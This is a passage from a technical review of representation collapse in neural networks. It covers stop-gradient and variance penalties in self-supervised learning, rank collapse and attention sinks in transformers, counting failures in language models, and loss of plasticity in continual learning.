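BYOL and SimSiam, two methods published in 2020, avoid complete collapse without negative pairs. They use a predictor and a stop-gradient, which means that the training program treats the target as a fixed number when it computes the weight changes. *Social-JEPA* (2026) writes the loss as

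|p(z_c) − sg(z_t)|²

where p is the predictor and sg marks the stop-gradient. SimSiam computes the target with the same encoder, while BYOL uses a slowly moving average of the encoder's past weights.

The constant solution still has zero loss, so these methods must work by changing the path training takes. Jing and colleagues credit Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) with the explanation. In Tian and colleagues' analysis, the predictor's eigenvectors align with those of the correlation matrix of its inputs, and this alignment plays a key part in preventing complete collapse.

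A one-dimensional calculation shows why both devices are necessary. Let the encoder multiply its input by w and the predictor multiply the result by p. The two views share content with variance v, and each adds independent noise with variance s. With half the squared error as the loss, w changes at the following rates:

| Version | Rate of change of w | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, no stop-gradient | −w × (average of (px − x′)²) | always shrinks |
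| Stop-gradient, no predictor | −ws | always shrinks |
| Both | wp(v − p(v + s)) | grows while p is between 0 and v/(v + s) |

Here x and x′ are the two views. The predictor's best setting is v/(v + s), and the encoder's weight grows as long as the predictor is below this value. Weight decay of strength η, which subtracts ηw from the rate, keeps the predictor slightly below it. But growth can balance decay only if v² is at least 4η(v + s). At η = 0.02, a direction with v = s = 1 can persist, but one with v = s = 0.1 cannot. Weak directions therefore disappear, which is consistent with the dimensional collapse researchers have observed in these methods.

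Theory for the full nonlinear methods is less complete. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that training with a stop-gradient or a moving-average target does not in general minimise any well-defined loss.

### Prescribing the spread directly

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, adds two penalties to the agreement loss. The first applies when the standard deviation of an embedding entry across the batch falls below a set value, usually 1, which keeps the entry from becoming constant. The second is the sum of the squared covariances between different entries. If two entries are identical and each has a standard deviation of 1, the first penalty is zero but their covariance is 1, so the second penalty pushes them to become less correlated.

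Variances and covariances do not fully describe a distribution. Suppose the first entry, z, is a standard Gaussian variable, and the second is z or −z with equal probability. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0, which satisfies VICReg's penalties, but all the points lie on two crossing lines.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use an X-shaped distribution like this one to motivate a stricter condition, that the embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. They consider a later user who trains a simple reader on the frozen embeddings for an unknown task. For a linear reader fitted by least squares, the total variance of the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of the embedding covariance. Eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5, although the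 total variance of the embeddings is the same. For two kinds of nonlinear reader, they prove under regularity assumptions that the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimises an average of the squared bias.

Their penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard Gaussian. For one direction, with projections u, the comparison is

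∫ w(t) |average of e^(itu) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

where w(t) is a weighting function and e^(−t²/2) is the value that the average takes for a Gaussian. If the projections along every direction are Gaussian, so is the whole distribution. In the X-shaped example, half of the projections onto one diagonal are exactly zero, which the comparison detects. If the network outputs only zeros, the average is 1 for every t, which is also far from the Gaussian value. LeJEPA adds this penalty to the agreement loss and needs no stop-gradient, moving-average copy or predictor for ordinary images. Balestriero and LeCun report 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on frozen features from a large vision transformer.

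### Does the Gaussian penalty do what it promises?

SIGReg is exact given unlimited directions and data, but training uses finite batches. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for collapsed batches that would still pass SIGReg when it is used as a statistical test. They confined 256 embeddings to a random subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. At the 5% level, every batch that used only 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those that used 32.

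Using more directions didn't help. If d-dimensional embeddings use only r dimensions but keep the right total variance, the variance of their projections differs between random directions. These differences have a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is about 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. But estimating a variance from n samples adds noise with a variance of about 2/n, or 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the variation between directions barely exceeds the noise however many directions the penalty uses. With a batch of 1,024, the noise variance falls to 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

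These batches were built to evade the penalty, so they show which embeddings it permits but not whether training produces them. But Das and Chaudhari also found that the participation ratio of the embeddings stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout actual LeJEPA training.

Their second objection is to the target itself. In an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the agreement loss makes the two dependent. For views of equal length, the loss is proportional to the sum of ρ²D over the images, where ρ is an embedding's length and D measures how much the directions of its views disagree. For example, a clear image might have D = 0.1 and an ambiguous one D = 0.4. If their embeddings have squared lengths of 9 and 4, the sum is 2.5 when the clear image has the longer embedding and 4.0 when the ambiguous image does. Ambiguous images therefore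 end up with shorter embeddings, and since they tend to lie between classes, length depends on direction.

Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, and tested both approaches on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg. With the separate penalties, it was 80.0% when they also penalised dependence between length and direction, and 81.0% when they didn't. A refined version, PolarReg, reached 82.4%. They prove that if the lengths and directions each have the distribution they would have under a Gaussian, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix is within 2/√d of 1. With 256 dimensions, every eigenvalue is between 0.875 and 1.125, so all the dimensions carry nearly equal variance. The paper doesn't claim that unused dimensions are harmless, although its title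 could suggest that.

*Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no natural choice of fixed covariance shape when the structure of later tasks is unknown. The isotropic target protects against the worst possible task, which real tasks may not resemble. Older, less principled methods also remain competitive. In Das and Chaudhari's own comparison on the full ImageNet, iBOT, which uses a moving-average teacher, reached 79.8%, while a PolarReg model of the same size trained for the same number of epochs reached 76.7%.

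### World models that avoid collapse and still lose detail

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. In the JEPA version, an encoder turns each video frame into an embedding, and a predictor uses that embedding and an action to predict the next embedding. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to that of a goal image. Maes and colleagues report that training with the prediction loss alone leads the encoder to give every frame the same embedding, and that adding SIGReg prevents this.

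On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position, Maes and colleagues' model had an 18% higher success rate than PLDM, an earlier model with a seven-term loss based on VICReg. Their model did worse than PLDM on Two-Room, a simple navigation task. They suggest this is because the penalty pushes the embeddings to spread over many more dimensions than such a simple environment has.

They also trained probes on the Push-T embeddings to recover the angle of the block. The correlation between the true angle and a linear probe's estimate was 0.90 for their model and 0.75 for PLDM. With a small neural network as the probe, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. PLDM's embeddings therefore kept nearly all of this information, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully recover.

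A model can avoid collapse and still lose information that a planner needs. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested a moving-average target, VICReg and Maes and colleagues' model on a task with cups. All three avoided collapse, but their embeddings mixed tipped cups with upright ones, so a planner that relies on distances between embeddings can mistake one for the other. More generally, *AVL-JEPA* (2026) says that the usual penalties protect overall variance and rank, but the model can still selectively lose information about what causes what. One remedy, proposed in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), is to require that the embeddings contain enough information to recover the agent's actions. This protects information about what the agent can affect, rather than variance in general.

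### Rank as a forecast of accuracy

Effective rank needs no labels, so it would be a convenient way to choose among self-supervised models if it predicted their accuracy. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) tested this on 110 models trained with five methods. They computed effective rank from the plain singular values of the embeddings of 25,600 images, then trained linear classifiers on up to 11 datasets.

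Within a given method, models with a higher rank were generally more accurate, both on ImageNet and on new datasets. Choosing settings by rank alone worked almost as well as choosing them with ImageNet's labels. For VICReg's covariance weight, the model chosen by rank scored 59.6% and the one chosen with labels scored 59.7%. For a temperature setting in DINO, another self-supervised method, the scores were 53.3% with rank and 54.6% with labels.

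Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. They argue that a linear classifier cannot output more independent patterns than its input contains, so some squared error must remain if the table of correct answers has a higher rank than the embeddings allow. This limit does not apply to accuracy. If a thousand classes are spaced around a circle, a linear classifier can in principle identify each one from two dimensions by choosing the direction closest to the input. The margins between classes would be tiny, which probably explains why the relation between rank and performance is much stronger in practice than in theory.

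A network can also have high rank and poor accuracy. One that assigned every picture an unrelated random vector would have full rank and be useless on new pictures. Garrido and colleagues found some degenerate full-rank models. When they trained on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals, they had to exclude models with implausibly high ranks before choosing one. On a dataset of cars, the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank. They also advise against comparing ranks between methods, since other differences affect accuracy.

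The forecast should be less reliable when training targets the spectrum directly. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added SIGReg to I-JEPA, an image model that predicts the embeddings of hidden patches, and effective rank rose from 107 to 186. A penalty that spreads variance can raise the rank even if the added variance carries nothing useful, so such models still need testing on real tasks.

### Why the layer before the head keeps more

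Garrido and colleagues measured rank and accuracy at different layers of the network. Most joint-embedding networks end in a projection head, a few layers that produce the embedding used to compute the loss. After training, engineers usually discard the head and use the representation that enters it.

Jing and colleagues measured how much this matters by training SimCLR with different projection heads and fitting a linear classifier to the 2,048-dimensional representation before the head.

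| Head during training | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5 |
| One linear layer | 61.1 |
| Linear, fixed, low rank | 62.3 |
| Linear, constrained to a rotation | 52.2 |
| None | 51.5 |

Without a projection head, the representation itself underwent dimensional collapse. The loss is applied only to the head's output, the embedding, so the head can remove differences between views while the layer before it keeps them. A head that only rotates the representation removes nothing, and it gave almost the same accuracy as no head. A fixed low-rank head ignores most directions of the representation, so the loss doesn't directly push the views to agree along them.

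To test this idea, Jing and colleagues removed the head and applied the contrastive loss to only part of the representation, a method they call DirectCLR. It reached 62.7%. The remaining entries receive no direct training signal, but they still contain information because the encoder has residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's. The training signal reaches every dimension of that earlier layer, and information learned there passes into the remaining entries.

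A colour or position that is hard to read from the embedding may therefore still be easy to read one or two layers earlier, much as supervised networks keep detail in the layers before the last. However, the linear analysis does not explain the best result in the table. Jing and colleagues say their theory cannot fully account for how a nonlinear head prevents dimensional collapse, and that DirectCLR still depends on the encoder's last nonlinear block to prevent it.

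## Attention averages tokens until they look alike

The collapses described so far develop over many training steps. Token vectors can also become alike within one forward pass, a single run of a text through the layers. The weights do not change during the pass, and the next text starts with distinct vectors again. Training sets the weights, which determine how fast the vectors converge.

The cause is attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, the design behind most language models. In each attention head, three weight matrices turn every token vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score sᵢⱼ, and the softmax function converts token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

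aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head's output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ.

Suppose a layer replaces each of two token vectors with 0.6 of itself plus 0.4 of the other. Their mean stays the same, but their difference is multiplied by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A difference of 1 becomes 0.2 after one layer, 0.04 after two and about 0.0000001 after ten. Rounding erases the difference once it is smaller than the precision of the stored numbers, though averaging alone never would.

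### Why the averaging speeds up

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers. Let X be a matrix with one row per token, and let res(X) be what remains after subtracting from every row the one vector that fits them all best. If res(X) is zero, all the rows are identical and the matrix has rank one (or zero). For a layer with one head, they proved that

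‖res(X′)‖ ≤ (4β/√d) ‖res(X)‖³

where X′ is the layer's output, β limits the combined size of the weight matrices and d is the number of dimensions in a query. Every layer cubes the spread again, so the exponent is 27 after three layers and 729 after six. This is why they call the convergence doubly exponential.

Tokens become alike faster than in the first example because real attention weights depend on the tokens. Each token can be written as a shared vector plus its own deviation. The part of a score that depends only on the token doing the reading cancels in the softmax, and the part that depends only on the token being read is the same for every reader. Only the product of the two tokens' deviations makes one reader's weights differ from another's. If the deviations halve, the differences between readers' weights fall to about a quarter. These weights average deviations that are also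 half as large, so the differences between outputs fall to about an eighth.

The table compares fixed weights with weights that depend on the tokens. The tokens start at 0.5 and −0.5, and in the last column the score between two tokens is their product.

| Layers | Difference with fixed weights | Difference with token-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0037 |
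| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00000001 |

The token-dependent weights are 0.62 and 0.38 in the first layer but 0.507 and 0.493 in the second, so each token receives almost the same average.

The theorem guarantees convergence only when the weights are small enough and the tokens start close together, but Dong and colleagues also observed it outside those conditions. Effective rank can fail to detect this kind of collapse because it does not measure how widely the tokens are spread.

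### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these, the difference between the tokens in the first example grows from 1 to 1.2 while their mean doubles. Relative to the mean, the difference falls to 0.6 of its previous size instead of 0.2. Ten such layers would still reduce it to 0.6% of its original size, but training can produce value weights that avoid this. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many weight settings keep the spread from shrinking at any depth. The simplest sets all the value weights to zero, so attention adds nothing.

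They also split the network's output into a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head or skips ahead at every layer. Without skip connections, every path goes through all the layers and its token vectors collapse. With them, short paths carry distinct token vectors to the output. In small transformers trained on three tasks, paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80% for memorising labels, 60% for sorting letters and 65% for finding the outer points of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. When the researchers removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors collapsed rapidly, whether or not the models had been trained.

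Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so they don't average tokens and can increase the differences between them. If such a layer enlarges distances by a factor of at most λ, the factor in the bound is also multiplied by λ. But the layer can also enlarge small, irrelevant changes to the input. Feed-forward layers did not visibly slow the collapse in the three models without skip connections, though Dong and colleagues caution that removing the connections gave those layers inputs unlike any from their training.

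### Causal masks and normalisation

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and the others move towards it. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that pure attention still collapses exponentially under such a mask. Their bound shrinks more slowly if tokens attend only to near neighbours, because the first token's influence then needs more layers to reach the last token. Attention concentrated on a few tokens also slows the collapse.

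Layer normalisation rescales each token vector to a standard length. Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role, since it amounts to further multiplications that cannot raise the rank. Wu and colleagues refuted this with a two-token example. The first token has settled at (0, 1) and the second is at (−0.5, −0.87). Attention replaces the second token with the average of the two, (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix adds twice this vector's first entry to its second, giving (−0.25, −0.43), and normalisation scales the result back to (−0.5, −0.87). The tokens therefore stay 150° apart at any depth. Without the rescaling, the second would converge to the first.

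Normalisation does not guarantee that tokens stay distinct. Wu and colleagues proved that tokens still collapse if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, under a mild condition on the starting tokens. In their simulations, relatively few starting points led to the arrangements that avoid collapse. But in four pretrained models, the token matrices stayed at full rank through every layer, even though the vectors gathered in a narrow cone.

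A network whose tokens already look alike when training starts may have trouble learning to make them distinct. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Noci and colleagues that the gradient for the query weights vanishes as the tokens become identical. If every token looks the same, changing the query cannot change what attention retrieves, so training has no signal for making attention more selective.

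### Long sequences with nearly the same final vector

A long text can cause a similar loss without extra layers. A language model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector alone. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once. It proves that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. Skip connections cannot keep these vectors apart, because both sequences end in the same token.

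Suppose a sequence has 1,999 ones followed by either one or two zeros, and a head averages all the digits equally. The averages are 0.9995 and 0.9990. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so it rounds both to 1. The head's output is then identical for the two sequences and can't be used to tell them apart, although the vectors of the individual tokens still contain the difference.

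In Gemma 7B, an open language model, the difference between the final vectors for two strings of ones was close to the limit of numerical precision when the strings were about 50 digits long. The difference also shrank with length for strings of varied digits, but more slowly. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Barbero and colleagues' proof assumes that the position encoding fades with distance, which they acknowledge is not always true in such models. They found the same convergence in simulated single layers with several other encodings.

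They also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger commercial model, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It found a zero at the start of the string much more easily. The causal mask helps explain this, since early tokens have more routes to the final vector. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 routes and the last has only one. A hint that the digit might not be a one also improved the answers considerably, so the model could still use the zero when prompted differently.

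Averaging also makes counting difficult, because an average preserves proportions but not totals. Without a causal mask or position information, attention produces the same vectors for the 1s and 0s in "10" as in "1100". Experiments tested Gemini 1.5 on adding up ones, counting them in two kinds of sequence and counting a repeated word. The model's errors grew rapidly with sequence length, and 100 was by far its most common answer. The experiments recorded only answers, so they don't establish that merged vectors caused the errors.

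### Newer models still lose count

Dai and Fan (2026, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*) asked 205 models to count identical items. For each model, they estimated the number of items beyond which most of its answers are wrong. Among the models for which they could locate this limit, the median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The median rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text the models accept grew about 80-fold. Turning on reasoning made no difference to the median in 77 matched pairs. Both models tested on copying also failed after a few hundred items.

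The failure therefore persists, but merging may not be its main cause. In six open models, Dai and Fan could read the count with a linear probe at every depth they tested, as long as the sequence was within the model's limit. Past the limit, the early-layer reading was no longer exact but still rose with the true count, while the last-layer reading fell. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a clearer case in three small models that cannot count. A linear probe could recover the count, but a late feed-forward layer overwrote it with a wrong answer.

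The errors are also evidence against simple merging. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and its last digit stayed correct. If neighbouring lengths had merged, the last digit should have been the first to go wrong. However, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the mistake could have occurred there.

### Attention sinks as a brake

Many attention heads in trained models give most of their weight to the first token, which is often only a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. The first token's value vector is often very small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing, and the skip connection carries the other tokens forward nearly unchanged.

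Suppose each token in the skip-connection example gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, 0.12 to itself and 0.08 to the other token. Each layer then shrinks the tokens' difference relative to their mean to 87% of its previous size, instead of 60%. After ten layers, 24% of the relative difference remains instead of 0.6%.

One head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. To measure how much attention mixes tokens, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the researchers removed the start marker.

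If sinks limit mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should need more of them. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% in the 70 billion model and 78% in the 405 billion model. In models of about 120 million parameters, all trained on the same total number of tokens, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became much more common with longer texts.

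Models trained without the start marker fixed in first position still formed a sink on whichever token came first. Models trained with the marker always in first position depended on it, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This increase is weak evidence about mixing, because these models were never trained on text without the marker. The training runs are better evidence that long texts encourage sinks, but they do not show that sinks form because they limit mixing.

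Other explanations start from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to Xiao and colleagues. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) similarly describes the first token's keys as biases that attract attention without contributing information. Both accounts describe how a head can do nothing, which is compatible with the brake as an explanation of why doing nothing is useful.

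A third line of work looks for what triggers attention sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the sink appears in the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that such extreme activations also compress the representation as a whole. One enormous vector can dominate a measure of the whole matrix while the other tokens remain distinct, so this compression does not necessarily contradict the idea that sinks slow the averaging of tokens.

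Training can also make a sink hard to undo. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) shows that when a head attends almost entirely to one token, the updates to its query and key weights nearly vanish. Sinks matter less in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps and lose little performance when researchers mask their main sinks.

Some newer designs give each head a gate that can suppress its output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes these designs and warns that similar-looking sinks can result from different computations. Fewer sinks in a gated model would fit both the softmax and brake accounts, because the gate gives the head another way to do nothing. A better test would hold the gates open and measure whether the tokens become more alike.

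## Networks trained on a stream of tasks lose active units and rank

Unlike the merging of token vectors, changes to a network's weights persist across inputs. A network trained on a series of tasks starts each task with the weights left by the previous one, and after enough tasks these can be a worse starting point than random weights.

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn a new task after earlier training. A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new tasks, however well it remembers old ones. This differs from forgetting, where learning a new task makes the network do badly on an old one. Measuring loss of plasticity takes a long series of new tasks that do not get harder.

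### Two thousand ImageNet tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built such a series from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which form about half a million possible pairs. In each task, a network with five hidden layers learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, from 600 training pictures per class. It trained for 250 epochs on each pair and kept its weights for the next, except those in the output layer, which the researchers reset.

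Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), the preprint of this work, that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The learning rate that worked best on the first two tasks eventually gave worse results than the linear classifier.

A second experiment makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained a ResNet on five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five more at a time until it had all 100, keeping the old pictures in the training set throughout. At first, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it did worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The network was no less accurate on classes added early than on those added late.

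Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of 800 tasks to see what changed inside it. Each task used MNIST's handwritten digits with the pixels of every picture rearranged in the same random way, and the rearrangement changed from task to task. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units. As its accuracy on new tasks fell, its weights grew and the effective rank of its layers, calculated from plain singular values, declined. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units died, meaning they output zero for every picture in a sample of 2,000.

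### Targets that the network produces itself

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, had already seen representations lose rank. Many of their methods train a network to estimate the total future reward of an action. The true total is unknown, so the training target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of later rewards. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that a network trained on such targets loses feature rank. They called this implicit under-parameterisation, because the network behaves as if it had fewer parameters than it does.

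In reinforcement learning, the task can also change even if the environment stays the same, because the program's behaviour determines which data it receives. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a standard method. With constant friction between the robot's feet and the floor, its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt. By then, most of the network's units were dormant and the rank of its representation had dropped sharply.

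### Frozen and duplicated units

The equations of gradient descent show why a dead unit tends to stay dead. Suppose a unit outputs f(z), where z = w·x + b, and let δ measure how the loss changes with that output. One training step changes the unit's incoming weights by

−η δ f′(z) x

where η is the learning rate and f′(z) is the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU, the slope is zero whenever z is negative. If z is negative for every input, the weights do not change, and the unit can recover only if its inputs do. Other activation functions have a milder version of the problem. The slope of tanh is 1 at z = 0 but only 0.00018 at z = 5, so a unit there learns about 5,500 times more slowly.

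Units can also lose their separate roles by becoming identical. Suppose two ReLU units each have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The network outputs 1 for an input of 1, but the target is 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step raises both incoming weights to 1.05 and both outgoing weights to 0.6. The units are still identical and will stay identical on every later task. Choosing training examples at random does not separate them, because both units receive the same examples.

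Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent cannot leave either state. Their result on duplicates also covers blocks of units whose individual weights differ, if certain sums of the weights match. It holds for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, provided the optimiser starts when the duplication does. Weight decay can break some of the symmetries.

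They tested the theory by training a network, widening it with copies of its units and then training it further. Ordinary gradient descent kept the copies identical. In fully connected networks, a single step with added noise 1% the size of the gradient began to separate them. Vision transformers also left the duplicated state after a small disturbance, but did not move far from it. Exact duplication is therefore easy to disrupt, and the more realistic problem is probably units that are nearly identical and separate slowly.

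A dead unit carries no information about the input, and two identical units carry no more information than one. Once no unit responds differently to two inputs, even a better decoder cannot tell them apart from the activations. The inputs themselves still differ, so a unit with newly initialized weights can learn to distinguish them again.

Joudaki and colleagues also argue that successful learning drives networks into these states. In neural collapse, for example, the last layer's vectors settle into a few directions, which encourages duplicate units. They prove that a nonlinear activation function raises the participation ratio of the units' correlation matrix unless every pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. If the ratio stops rising, only those two kinds of pair can remain, and perfectly correlated units are duplicates. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and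 compares a layer before and after its activation function, so it does not describe how the layer changes over training. The supporting evidence is correlational. On 40 tasks made from Tiny ImageNet, dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell.

### Growing weights

Large weights can slow learning even if every unit is active. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights before such a layer does not change the network's output, but it halves the gradient with respect to those weights. Each step of plain gradient descent is half as long, and the weight vector is twice as long. The step therefore changes the vector's direction a quarter as much as it did before the doubling. With Adam, which largely cancels out the size of the gradient, the step changes the direction half as much as before.

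In such a network, changing the length of a weight vector does not affect the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to the vector and, by Pythagoras' theorem, every step makes the vector longer. A vector of length 1 that takes 300 steps of length 0.1 ends up with length √(1 + 300 × 0.01) = 2. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes how this growth reduces the effective learning rate, and identifies a related problem that controlling the overall size of the weights does not solve.

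The training signal passes backwards through each weight matrix, which scales it along different directions by the matrix's singular values. A singular value of 0.01 reduces the signal reaching earlier layers to 1% along its direction. This does little harm if later tasks use the directions with large singular values, but a new task may need the directions with small ones. Kastner and colleagues tested this by varying how many large singular values networks started with, while keeping the overall size of each matrix constant. Networks with fewer large values needed more steps to learn a set of MNIST digits perfectly.

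Unlike most studies of plasticity, this experiment changes the suspected cause directly. The accompanying theorem is weaker because it covers a two-layer linear network, and its lower bound on the delay grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value.

### Directions with no curvature

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* that networks lose plasticity when the loss has appreciable curvature along only a few directions in weight space at the start of a new task. This lack of curvature could underlie several of these symptoms. Curvature is measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction.

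A simplified model shows why this matters. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, split the error on a new task into components that shrink independently. After K training steps, each component has been multiplied by

(1 − ηλ)ᴷ

where λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a standard approximation to the Hessian. The ImageNet tasks allowed 3,000 steps each. At a learning rate of 0.01, a component with λ = 0.23 shrinks to a thousandth of its size in that time, but one with λ = 0.001 keeps 97% of it. If much of the new task's error lies in components of the second kind, the network cannot learn the task within its budget.

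Under a further approximation, the rank of a layer's Hessian is the rank of the activations entering the layer multiplied by the rank of the gradients propagated back to it. If these ranks are 100 and 10, the layer has 1,000 directions of curvature. If dead and duplicate units cut the activations' rank to 50, the layer would have 500.

Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian's eigenvalues at the start of new ImageNet tasks. At task 50 the network still had many directions with positive curvature, but by task 300 only a few isolated eigenvalues were clearly different from zero. They report that this spectral collapse came before the failure to learn. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be a result of that failure, although something else could have caused both.

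### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds one operation to ordinary training. The program keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, defined as the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Occasionally, it gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit then has no effect on the output at first and would count as useless, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the program replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 steps.

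With this method, accuracy was higher on the 5,000th ImageNet task than on the first. The table compares it with other methods on the rearranged MNIST digits. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and Shrink and Perturb does the same but also adds a little random noise to the weights. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Method | Weight size | Dead units | Effective rank, compared with ordinary training | Accuracy on new tasks |
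|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Grows | Increase | – | Falls |
| L2 regularisation | Stops growing | Increase | Lower | Falls less |
| Shrink and Perturb | Stops growing | Fewer | Lower | Hardly falls |
| Continual backpropagation | Stops growing | Almost none | Higher | Does not fall |
| Dropout | Grows | Increase | About the same | Falls more |
| Adam | Grows | About 60% | Much lower | Falls sharply |

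Shrink and Perturb preserved almost all of the network's plasticity, even though the network's effective rank was lower than in ordinary training. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse but didn't change any of the three internal measurements much, so the loss must have at least one cause that they don't capture.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity needs a continual source of randomness. Their ImageNet results do not fully support this, since L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. But Prakash and colleagues found that L2 regularisation failed on the ImageNet tasks, and that continual backpropagation failed on the growing CIFAR-100 problem, where Dohare and colleagues had reported complete success. The ranking of remedies evidently depends on details of the training set-up.

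Kastner and colleagues instead adjust whole weight matrices. Their method periodically moves every singular value into a fixed range, for example between ½ and 2, so no matrix can shrink a signal to less than half its size. This changes each matrix only as much as the chosen range requires, whereas resetting a layer discards everything it has learned.

### Does low rank cause the loss?

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues linked plasticity to curvature and, according to Lewandowski and colleagues, found that growing weights do not necessarily cause plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues also showed that the longer a network trains on a first task, the more slowly it learns the next.

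Lewandowski and colleagues then looked for cases in which the usual explanations fail. They trained networks on 1,280 MNIST pictures and shuffled the labels for each new task. Networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs) lost plasticity. Those with tanh did not, even though the rank of their representations fell, so low rank is not always harmful. The tanh networks did lose plasticity on the full MNIST dataset.

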